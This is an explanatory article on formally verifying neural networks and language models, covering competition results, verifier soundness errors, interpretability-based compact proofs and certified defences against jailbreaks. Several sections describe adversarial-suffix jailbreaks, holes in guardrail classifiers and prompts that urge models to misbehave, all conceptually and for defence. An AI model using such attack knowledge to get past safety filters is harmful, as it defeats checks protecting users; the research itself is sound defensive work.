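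α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A new tool called Vibecheck settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks.

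| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Inputs covered by each query | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A region of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | A square with sides from −2 to 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to one picture | 123 | 0 | 77 |
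| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one picture | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | Small changes to one picture | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 18 proofs for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, each cover slight changes to a single picture, and some of the queries let only one pixel vary. No tool proved anything about all the pictures VGG-16 might receive, and nobody has written down the right answer for each of them. The parameter count in the second column therefore doesn't show that verification works in general for networks this large, or that it will soon reach language models.

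A large network is manageable when the changes to a picture are small, because most units then stay on the same side of zero and the number of undecided units, k, can be small. Permitting a wider range of pictures would leave more units undecided and loosen the bounds.

The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, and the proofs cover a whole square of inputs. But each network takes only two numbers as input, and most of its weights are zero. A verifier can cut a square into small pieces far more easily than a space with thousands of dimensions, because halving every side gives four pieces for a square but 2³⁰⁷² for a box with 3,072 dimensions.

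Vision transformers, which use the same basic design as modern language models, were much harder for the tools. The networks in the benchmark have only about 70,000 parameters because the designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads, the parts that combine information from different areas of a picture. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Each query allows every colour value to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in a standard digital image. Even so, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 77 of the 200 queries. The designers had removed the queries that a simple method could prove, so these results understate how often proofs succeed on typical pictures.

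Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shows directly that a network's size and behaviour do not determine how hard a property is to prove. Its program rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing exactly the same function, so the property still holds but is harder to prove.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The competition included image classifiers trained with some of the best current methods for this. One classified 83.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly under any change of up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks and 60,000 queries, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. Training for verification clearly helps, but so far it has reduced accuracy considerably, even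 for protection against changes that people can barely see.

### When the verifier is wrong

In the competition, a tool that reports a counterexample must supply the input so that the organisers can run the network on it, but a tool can report a proof without supplying any evidence. This is a weakness, because a false claim of proof earns full points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT came first by reporting proofs for all 200 queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may have a better method, but some of its proofs may also be wrong. It received ten penalties for wrong answers on other benchmarks, and another verifier, Marabou, also reported a perfect score on the vision transformers in 2023. *SoundnessBench* recounts that Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The competition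 could not readily catch such a mistake because the benchmark's designers had removed almost every query with a known counterexample.

One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 networks, each built from a logic puzzle, and half of the puzzles have a solution. Each network fails on some input exactly when its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that reports "holds" for a solvable puzzle must be wrong.

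*SoundnessBench* hides counterexamples in small networks by training each network to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere near them. It keeps only the counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find, including an attack that runs from 1,000 different starting points for 5,000 steps each. The benchmark has 206 of these counterexamples across 26 networks.

Several leading verifiers wrongly reported proofs that some of these failures did not exist. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported all nine false properties as true in one of their settings. The 2023 version of Marabou did the same for 19 of the 20 false properties of the two vision transformers in the set. On most of the other networks, no tool made this error.

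The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library that both tools use. It computed wrong bounds for certain pooling layers, which average neighbouring values. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Before the fix, an auditor who saw the two tools agree might have mistaken a shared error for independent confirmation.

Even in code without such bugs, small rounding errors can add up to wrong results over many operations. A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always stays inside the range. Tsao and Talbot tested several tools on nine SAT ReLU networks after turning off the attacks that would normally find counterexamples first. α,β-CROWN wrongly reported two faulty networks as safe on a CPU, and one of the two on a GPU. PyRAT wrongly reported both as safe on a GPU.

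Tsao and Talbot attribute the faulty proofs to rounding, although nine networks are too few to rule out other causes. In normal use, the attacks would probably have found these counterexamples before the faulty proofs could matter, and α,β-CROWN made no errors on the full benchmark in either year's competition. But an attack can correct a false proof only if it finds a counterexample, and attacks often miss unknown failures.

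Careful rounding is also slow. PyRAT offers it only on ordinary processors, where it settled one of the nine networks within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot's tool, JET, rounds carefully on both kinds of processor and made no errors, but it settled only two. In 2025, PyRAT's developers told Kaulen and colleagues, without qualification, that it handles rounding correctly. They narrowed this claim to ordinary processors in their 2026 description.

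A proof may not apply to the deployed network even if the verifier rounds perfectly, because the deployed network does its own rounding. Szász and colleagues show that range arithmetic can produce bounds that reliably contain the ideal network's output but miss the deployed network's, unless the verifier accounts for the order in which the hardware adds numbers. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a possible solution because its rounding errors have known limits.

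Rounding also makes it harder to say what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the specified range, to allow for numerical error. For example, the faulty three-unit network's output never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 1, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 someone could submit x = 1.0001, where the output is about 2.1. One tool could then correctly prove the claim while another earned points for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026, under which the input must satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output falls just short of violating the specification can still earn points, but it no longer counts against another tool's proof.

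The organisers' longer-term goal is for every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This would bring a "holds" result much closer to a full certificate, because an auditor would have to trust only the checker, which can be far simpler than the verifier. It would also matter less whether a person or an AI agent wrote the verifier. For the repaired network, such a proof takes two lines. When the input x is between −1 and 0, the output is −x, which is at most 1, and when x is between 0 and 1, the output is x, which is also at most 1. For a network with k undecided units, a case-by-case proof could need up to 2ᵏ lines.

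## Does understanding a network make the proof shorter?

The two-line proof for the repaired network is short because its author recognised that the network computes the absolute value of x. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such understanding can also shorten proofs about trained networks. The simplest proof is brute force, which runs the network on every permitted input and requires no understanding of it. In a compact proof, researchers work out what algorithm the network has learned. A verifier then checks how closely the weights follow that algorithm, and infers the network's answers on inputs it never runs.

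### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each was trained from a different random seed, so their weights differ. Each network has a single attention head, which sets how much each position in the input contributes to the output. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. On average, the networks get 99.92% of them right.

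Each proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy, the share of inputs it answers correctly. A program reads the network's weights and computes the bound, b, and a mathematical argument shows that b can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program based on a wrong explanation of the network gives a low b, but b is still a valid lower bound.

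In these networks, the attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1 in the number, then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. For the inputs 7, 40, 12 and 38, about 92% of the attention goes to the 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This greatly reduces the number of cases to check. In the input 12, 40, 7, 31, for example, the 12 and the 7 might together pull the output away from 40. The head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of two distractors can't do more harm than the worse one alone. The verifier therefore only needs to check sequences that keep the 40 and the final 31 and use at most one other number from the original. It considers at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of three numbers and allows for how often each one appears.

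The three-number proof saves more computation as the list gets longer. Each extra number multiplies the possible inputs by 64, while the proof's length grows only with the square of the list's length. Going from four numbers to 20 would make the proof about 25 times as long, but brute force would have to check 2¹²⁰ inputs.

### What the shorter proofs gave up

The team tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the three-number proof and 100 variants that consider only two numbers at a time. The table shows average results for five of them. The last column is the unproved share multiplied by the 16.8 million inputs.

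| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Inputs not proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 790,000 |
| Two at a time | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 5.0 million |
| Two at a time, adding worst cases naively | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 10.9 million |
| Two at a time, with a crude approximation of one part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 16.8 million |

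The three-number proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof and loses less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof by a further factor of only 16 but loses another 25 points.

Even 95.31% is a weak result for someone who wants to rule out a failure, because a backdoor needs only one trigger, which could be anywhere among 790,000 inputs. The verifier could run the network on all of them, but that would take about a twentieth of the work of brute force and lose most of the saving.

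The difference between the 70.2% and 34.9% rows comes from one piece of understanding. Considering two numbers at a time means bounding parts of the calculation separately and adding the worst cases, which also made range arithmetic too loose. Suppose the right answer wins whenever f + g is positive, and both terms depend on a number y. When y = 0, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. When y = 1, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. The sum is never below 9, but the separate minimums of 0 and −1 add up to −1, which doesn't prove that the right answer wins.

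The remedy is to move the average of g for each y (0 or 10) into f. Then f is 10 in both cases and the rest of g is at least −1, so the bound is 9. This works when g varies a lot with y and little with anything else. The team knew where this was true from studying the weights.

### Leftovers without a pattern

An explanation of a trained network is only approximately true. In these networks, the attention scores for every pair of numbers form a table, and the scores depend almost entirely on the size of the numbers. The main pattern in the table is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The rest looks like noise, but a proof still has to account for it, and a verifier that doesn't know how it behaves has to assume it does the most damage possible.

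Suppose training had produced the two-unit network for the absolute value along with 1,000 stray units, each of which raises or lowers the output by up to 0.001. If their signs are random, their effects mostly cancel and shift the output by roughly √1000 × 0.001, or 0.03. A verifier that uses only the size of each effect must allow for all of them raising the output, which adds 1. Its bound on the output is then 2, so it can't prove the limit of 1.2 even though the network stays well below it.

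The worst-case total of n errors grows in proportion to n, but the typical total grows only in proportion to √n, so the gap between them widens in larger networks. Depth widens it further, because each layer's errors carry into the next. If each layer could at worst double an error, the bound after 30 layers would be about a billion times the original error, even if real errors hardly grew.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors, and they encountered it within a single layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the product leaves a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying also leaves small errors, but their worst-case combination is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound from that approach was trivial.

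This is a more serious obstacle than the human effort involved. Eight researchers worked on the proofs for a network that a programmer could replace with one line of code, though people can hire help or hand the work to an AI. But if the leftovers cancel for no reason that fits into a short argument, there is no short proof to find. Gross and colleagues speculate that this is often the case, and they suggest that future work might accept estimates of typical behaviour in place of worst-case proofs.

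### Addition and rearrangement

The networks that find the largest number contain no ReLUs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one with 512 of them, trained to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that the ReLUs estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, as students do in a first calculus course. For a possible answer c and a frequency k, the exact area is

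∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The cosine on the right is largest when c is the correct answer. Each ReLU supplies the rectangle at one value of φ, and the network combines the results for four frequencies.

Running every input shows that the rectangles miss the true area by 3% to 5% on average. Yip and colleagues could prove bounds of 48% to 70% on this error from the weights alone. They count any bound below 100% as informative, which is fair as a test of the explanation, but these bounds are more than ten times the real error. The bounds are loose because too many rectangles in one place partly make up for too few nearby, and the team had no way to account for this without a lot of computation. The bounds also cover only this step in the calculation, so they do not prove that the network's answers are right.

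The follow-up with the best bounds is *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), in which Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as a single rearrangement, and the networks were trained to predict that one from the first two. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that running it on one input shows how far the right answer's score exceeds the others on every input. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can stray from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the real scores can close the gap by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could close it by 6, the verifier has to count that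 input as a failure.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but 0% for about half of the 100. Brute force found an average accuracy of 100%, so the zeros reflect gaps in the explanation rather than mistakes by the networks. In many of the failed cases, Wu and colleagues could see where the weights differed from their explanation. An earlier explanation by other researchers, which experiments had seemed to support, proved 0% for every network.

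So far, compact proofs have been more useful for grading explanations than for certifying networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used criteria from the philosophy of science to compare four ways of explaining networks, including sparse autoencoders, and judged compact proofs a promising approach. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the researchers may have turned a good explanation into an unnecessarily pessimistic proof.

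### Can AI write the missing proofs?

Writing proofs takes much less human labour now than it did at the time of those experiments. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote largely autonomously in 11 days. Gross and Agrawal now work on proofs about ordinary software. The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reported that they had launched a company called Theorem. Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another and verify the result. The company estimates that this took two person-days instead of 2.75 person-years.

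Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a joint project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines. The proofs show that 239 small test programs, which feed data into the libraries, each exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs.

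Within those limits, these are proofs of absence, and they cover very many inputs. A 64-megabyte file can have more than 10 to the power of 150 million different contents. The number of possible inputs therefore doesn't explain why trained networks are hard to verify.

Ordinary code is easier to verify because programmers usually have a reason to think it works. Someone who writes a loop to read a file may rely on the position counter always being smaller than the file's length. If a proof shows that this is true at the start and that each pass through the loop keeps it true, then it is true for files of any length. When the programmer's reason is wrong, someone can correct the code, and Claude patched some of the bugs it found.

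Trained weights provide such reasons only in part. Training gave the networks of Gross and colleagues an algorithm that people could recognise, but it also left the noise, because it rewarded correct answers and not how easily they could be proved correct. Developers can't fix a thousand stray weights one by one. They can retrain a network to make proofs easier, but this reduces its accuracy.

A longer proof will not make up for a lack of understanding either. If a proof needs one line for each on/off combination of the undecided units, 180 million lines can cover 27 units, and a thousand times as many lines would cover only about ten more.

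AI might help more by finding better explanations. Wu and colleagues got from 0% to nearly 100% on some networks by noticing structure that earlier researchers had missed, so part of what looks like noise in other networks may also have a pattern. An AI could search for such patterns in far more weights than people can study. Nobody knows how much of what remains unexplained in a large model it could explain, and if Gross and colleagues are right about structureless errors, some of it has no short explanation.

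Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to write the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck in software verification has already moved from constructing proofs to specifying and modelling the system. They write for a company that sells verification services, but their point applies even more strongly to language models, whose harms are much harder to specify than a crash. Claude could perhaps prove that the software running a language model never crashes, but that proof would guarantee nothing about what the model writes.

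## What has been proved about full-size language models?

Developers would most like to prove that a language model never gives a harmful reply, whatever the prompt. Nobody has proved this for a full-size model under any useful definition of harm. Researchers have proved narrower claims, for instance by fixing the prompt or studying only one layer.

### Why proofs about the whole model fail

In a transformer, the ranges from bound propagation soon become too wide to be useful, partly because of attention. An attention head gives each of the K tokens it reads a score, s, and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

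weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The head then outputs an average of the tokens' values, using these weights.

Suppose an attention head reads two tokens with values 0 and 1, and their scores are always equal but can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Both weights are then always ½, so the output is always 0.5. A verifier that tracks only the range of each score must also allow for scores of 1 and −1, which would give an output of 0.12, and scores of −1 and 1, which would give 0.88. It must then use the range 0.12 to 0.88 for the next layer instead of the single value 0.5.

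*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the tightest bound that the score ranges allow. To find the lowest possible output, the method sorts the tokens by value and tries all K + 1 cut-offs, each time giving the tokens below the cut-off their highest permitted scores and the rest their lowest. In the example above it would still return 0.12, because the ranges leave out the fact that the two scores move together.

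On small image classifiers that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, the method raised the share of correctly classified pictures that had a proof from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In a synthetic test, the share with a proof fell from 18.0% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more, while language models often read thousands of tokens.

Text also makes it hard to decide what to prove. Image verifiers usually consider small pixel changes, which don't alter a picture's meaning. But a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning ("now" and "not" differ by one letter), while a complete rewording can preserve it. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that nobody has found a workable definition of a neighbourhood of texts with similar meanings.

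A verifier could instead cover all texts up to some length, but a method that only runs the model must, in the worst case, try every text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with the length, as Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. Developers could also keep the ranges narrower by training a model so that its output can change only slowly with its input. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such limits become more pessimistic with each layer and stop the model from focusing its attention sharply. They propose translating transformers into weighted automata, simpler machines that existing methods can analyse. So far the translation covers a one-layer model, and building the automaton requires running the model on every text up to a chosen length.

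### Every reply to one prompt

Fixing the prompt avoids both problems. The verifier no longer needs ranges, because it can run the model on an actual input and read the probability of each next token. The remaining difficulty is the number of possible replies.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a program of the same name that bounds the probability that a model's reply to one prompt is acceptable. A second program, called an oracle, checks whether a complete reply is acceptable. BEAVER arranges the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

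Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary model that is asked to list files and replies with a computer command. The oracle rejects any reply containing `rm`, which deletes files, or either of two other forbidden strings. The model begins with `ls` 60% of the time and follows it with `-la` in 60% of those cases, so the partial reply `ls -la` has a probability of 0.36. The model usually stops there, so the complete reply `ls -la` has a probability of 0.30.

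The ends of the branches explored so far make up the frontier. Each end is a complete reply that the oracle has accepted, a complete reply that it has rejected, or an unresolved branch. BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the reply on that branch is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all the possible next tokens, then splits the branch. If the reply is complete, the oracle checks it. The table shows how the bounds change as the oracle checks four replies.

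| Reply judged | Its probability | Verdict | Probability of an acceptable reply is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0 | 1 |
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Accepted | 0.30 | 1 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | Accepted | 0.48 | 1 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Accepted | 0.58 | 1 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Rejected | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The lower bound on the probability of an acceptable reply is the total probability of the accepted replies, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected ones. The true probability lies between these bounds however the unresolved branches turn out. BEAVER stops after eight runs of the model because every unresolved branch then has a probability below 0.08, the tolerance chosen for the example. By that point it has proved that the probability of an unacceptable reply is between 9% and 42%. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that taking the most probable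 branch first requires the least computation to reach any chosen tolerance.

The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that urged the model to misbehave. A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER proved that the probability of a bad reply was above 10%, safe if BEAVER proved that it was at most 10%, and open otherwise. The table gives the results for 300 prompts on each of two tasks.

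| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

These are real proofs about large models, and each takes only about two minutes. BEAVER also ran the model fewer times than a method that samples whole replies, yet proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky. But a prompt labelled "safe" may still produce a bad reply one time in ten, and the proofs cover only the first 32 tokens of a reply, or roughly two dozen words.

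The number of model runs needed grows quickly as the bounds tighten. For Qwen3-4B on coding prompts, lowering the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 took about five times as many runs and cut the average gap between the bounds from 25 percentage points to 15. If that trend continued, reducing the gap to one percentage point would take around 100 million runs per prompt.

Good behaviour can be especially hard to certify because a model can refuse in many ways, each of them improbable. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this when they tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 301 samples from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER could prove the answer safe in only one of these samples, and that proof covers only the answers that could follow that sample's reasoning.

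Many products drop unlikely tokens before choosing the next one, which makes the tree of possible outputs much smaller. With one such setting, only 9 of the 300 coding prompts tested on Qwen3-4B remained undecided, while 102 were risky and 189 were safe. A proof of this kind holds only for the setting used, and anyone who downloads the weights can change that setting.

The bounds also depend on the exact probabilities that the program reads, which vary slightly from run to run. Repeating an identical run changed the verdict on three to six of the 300 prompts. An auditor who wanted a lasting certificate would have to allow for this variation, as careful verifiers allow for rounding.

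Wadhwa and colleagues use random sampling to extend their results to many prompts. For all five models, they show with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the hostile prompts in a privacy test are risky, meaning that the model reveals a leaked email address more than 10% of the time. This result certifies that a failure is present. To certify that risky prompts are rare, an auditor would have to count every prompt whose status is still open as risky.

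BEAVER needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which outsiders usually cannot get for a commercial model. But it does not examine the model's activations or look for structure in its weights.

### Using activations to search for harm

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) do use activations in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They also explore the tree of replies to one prompt, but they look only for harmful ones. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies and take the difference between the two groups' average activations, much as Anthropic's researchers did to build their probe. The search then favours fairly probable partial replies whose activations point in the harmful direction.

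The result holds even if the direction is wrong. The probabilities that the model assigns to the harmful replies the search finds add up to a lower bound on the total probability of harm. A poor direction would only make the search find fewer harmful replies, which would weaken the bound.

In one test, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B how to make an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Limited to 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply, which showed only that the probability of one was between 0 and 5.2%, at 95% confidence. The guided search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. For a similar question to another model, Phi-4, it proved a lower bound of about 2 in 100 trillion.

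No feasible amount of sampling would have found the second failure. However, a lower bound of 2 in 100 trillion would also hold if the true rate were 2 in 100. The method can therefore prove that a model sometimes fails on a prompt, but not that failures are absent or even rare.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of the one-sided search. On 50 toxicity prompts for Qwen3-4B, BEAVER proved 8 risky and 22 safe, while the one-sided search, which cannot prove a prompt safe, proved 6 risky. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 47 risky and the one-sided search 20. So following the most probable branches worked better than following the activations. But they counted only failures with a probability above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer ones.

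### The last layer of a safety filter

Many companies protect a language model with a guardrail classifier, a second model that reads each prompt or reply and blocks the harmful ones. Kezins and colleagues tried to prove that such a classifier catches a whole region of harmful inputs. They avoided having to bound a transformer by studying only the classifier's last step. By then, the transformer has turned the text into a list of activations, x. The classifier computes the score σ(w·x + b), as a linear probe does, and flags the text if the score is above a threshold, τ.

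Researchers defined harm by running 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drawing a box around the resulting activations. In the simplest kind of box, activation i can take any value from lᵢ, the lowest seen, to uᵢ, the highest. The claim to prove is that every point in the box scores above the threshold τ.

Because σ always rises with its input, the lowest score occurs where w·x + b is lowest. Each term wᵢxᵢ depends on only one activation, so the verifier can minimise the terms separately. It takes lᵢ where the weight is positive and uᵢ where it is negative:

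lowest value of w·x + b = b + Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

If σ of this number is above τ, the claim holds for the whole box. If not, the box has a hole, meaning a point that the classifier would let through. The calculation is exact and takes a fraction of a second.

A small example shows why a hole may not matter. Let w = (2, −1), b = 0 and τ = 0.5, and suppose two toxic texts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 3). Their scores are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(3) = 0.95, so the classifier labels both as toxic. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first activation and from 0 to 3 in the second. The lowest score in the box is σ(−1) = 0.27, at the corner (1, 3). This is below τ, so the box has a hole, but there may be no text that produces those activations.

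Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried single boxes rotated to fit the data more tightly, and sets of smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. Every arrangement had a hole, but they could not turn the holes back into text, so they do not know which ones a real prompt could reach.

They did find real failures among the texts they had used to build the boxes. Some of these toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. But any box drawn around a text the classifier misses must contain a hole. Running the classifier on the same texts would have revealed those failures without any verification.

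Even a box without holes might cover few new prompts. For the Llama classifier, a box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23 of 100 other toxic texts that the researchers had held back. A bigger box would contain more of them, but also more points that no text produces.

The researchers also fitted bell curves to the activations and calculated that the classifier would flag 90% of the fitted distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold for BERT raised its share to 100% after rounding, but the classifier then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. These percentages depend on how well the curves describe harmful prompts that nobody has collected.

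### An interpretation that survives paraphrase

A proof can also be about the interpretation of a model. An auditor who reads features from a sparse autoencoder relies on a replacement network, a sparse, more readable network that stands in for part of the model. Another kind of replacement network is a transcoder, which imitates the computation a layer applies to each token after attention. Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* how much a replacement network can differ from the part it replaces.

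Let H be a set of activations at one layer. A sparse autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on H if, for every h in H, no entry of h differs from its reconstruction by more than δ. For a transcoder, δ instead bounds the difference between its output and the output of the layer it replaces. A verifier can combine the model's layer and its replacement into one network that outputs their difference, then use bound propagation to find the smallest δ it can prove.

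Ladner and Althoff construct H by taking a sentence, choosing a word in it and paraphrasing the text before that word. They record the activations at the chosen word for each paraphrase and find the smallest box that contains them. The resulting claim covers every point in the box, but only for one word in one sentence at one layer.

Before proving anything, they attacked the interpretations by searching these boxes for points where the strongest features changed. In the worst layer of GPT-2, swapping one word for a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the sparse autoencoder's top 20 features in place, and a full rephrasing left about two. The sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B kept roughly 15 after a synonym swap and 10 after a full rephrasing.

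One example is a request about how someone could "culture a sample". Changing "someone" to "somebody" created a box in which the search found a point where all four biology features dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features might then miss that the request was about growing microbes. As with the holes in the guardrail boxes, though, there may be no real sentence that produces that point. The features may also change because the underlying model itself processes the new wording differently. Single-synonym swaps changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

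Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6 to make it easier to verify, which lowered the proved δ by about 90%. The median δ was still around 50, and δ was above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. The boxes typically extended only about 0.7 in each direction from their centres, so the proof permits errors many times larger than the differences between the paraphrases. But in boxes that extended only 0.01 each way, retraining raised the median δ from 11 to 30.

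The verifier can also prove that some features stay in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Only two or three of the 20 passed this test, even after retraining. An auditor could rely on those few if their labels were right.

These proofs treat each layer separately. To join them into a proof about the whole model, the researchers would have to show that every output a layer produces from inputs in its box falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes are about five times too small. Enlarging the boxes would loosen the bounds and might require larger boxes in later layers too. The researchers hope to close the gap by retraining parts of the model, but have not yet tried this.

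Until then, the boxes are known to contain only the activations of the paraphrases the researchers ran, and another paraphrase's activations could fall outside them. Even a small δ might not rule out danger, because a tiny error in one activation was enough to hide the three-unit network's failure.

### Certificates that ignore the internals

A developer can also put a language model inside a simple procedure and prove something about the procedure. *Erase-and-check*, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), is a defence against attackers who add a string of tokens to a harmful request to get it past a filter. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version made by erasing the last 1 to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

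If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The procedure therefore blocks the attack whenever the filter flags the original, whatever the added tokens are.

The procedure needs only 21 runs of the filter to cover all 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings of 20 tokens. It works because it erases the ending, however strange the ending is. The proof doesn't require access to the filter's weights and would hold for a filter of any size.

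The guarantee covers only requests that the filter already recognises, so a harmful request in new words can still get through. Running time is the defence's main limitation, especially if the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere, because there are about 75 million ways to delete five tokens from a 100-token prompt. More checks also mean more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, running 21 checks per prompt would block 19% of harmless prompts.

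Randomised smoothing is a related method first used on images. A program adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the classifier's majority answer. A small change to the picture can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority proves that no small change would alter the result. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this noise has no direct equivalent for text, because a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, so its method randomly removes parts of the prompt instead.

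SmoothLLM, a version for chatbots, changes random characters in copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies. If the changes to each copy independently defeat an attack 80% of the time, the attack succeeds on a majority of 11 copies only about 1.2% of the time. The defence multiplies the compute needed for each reply by the number of copies.

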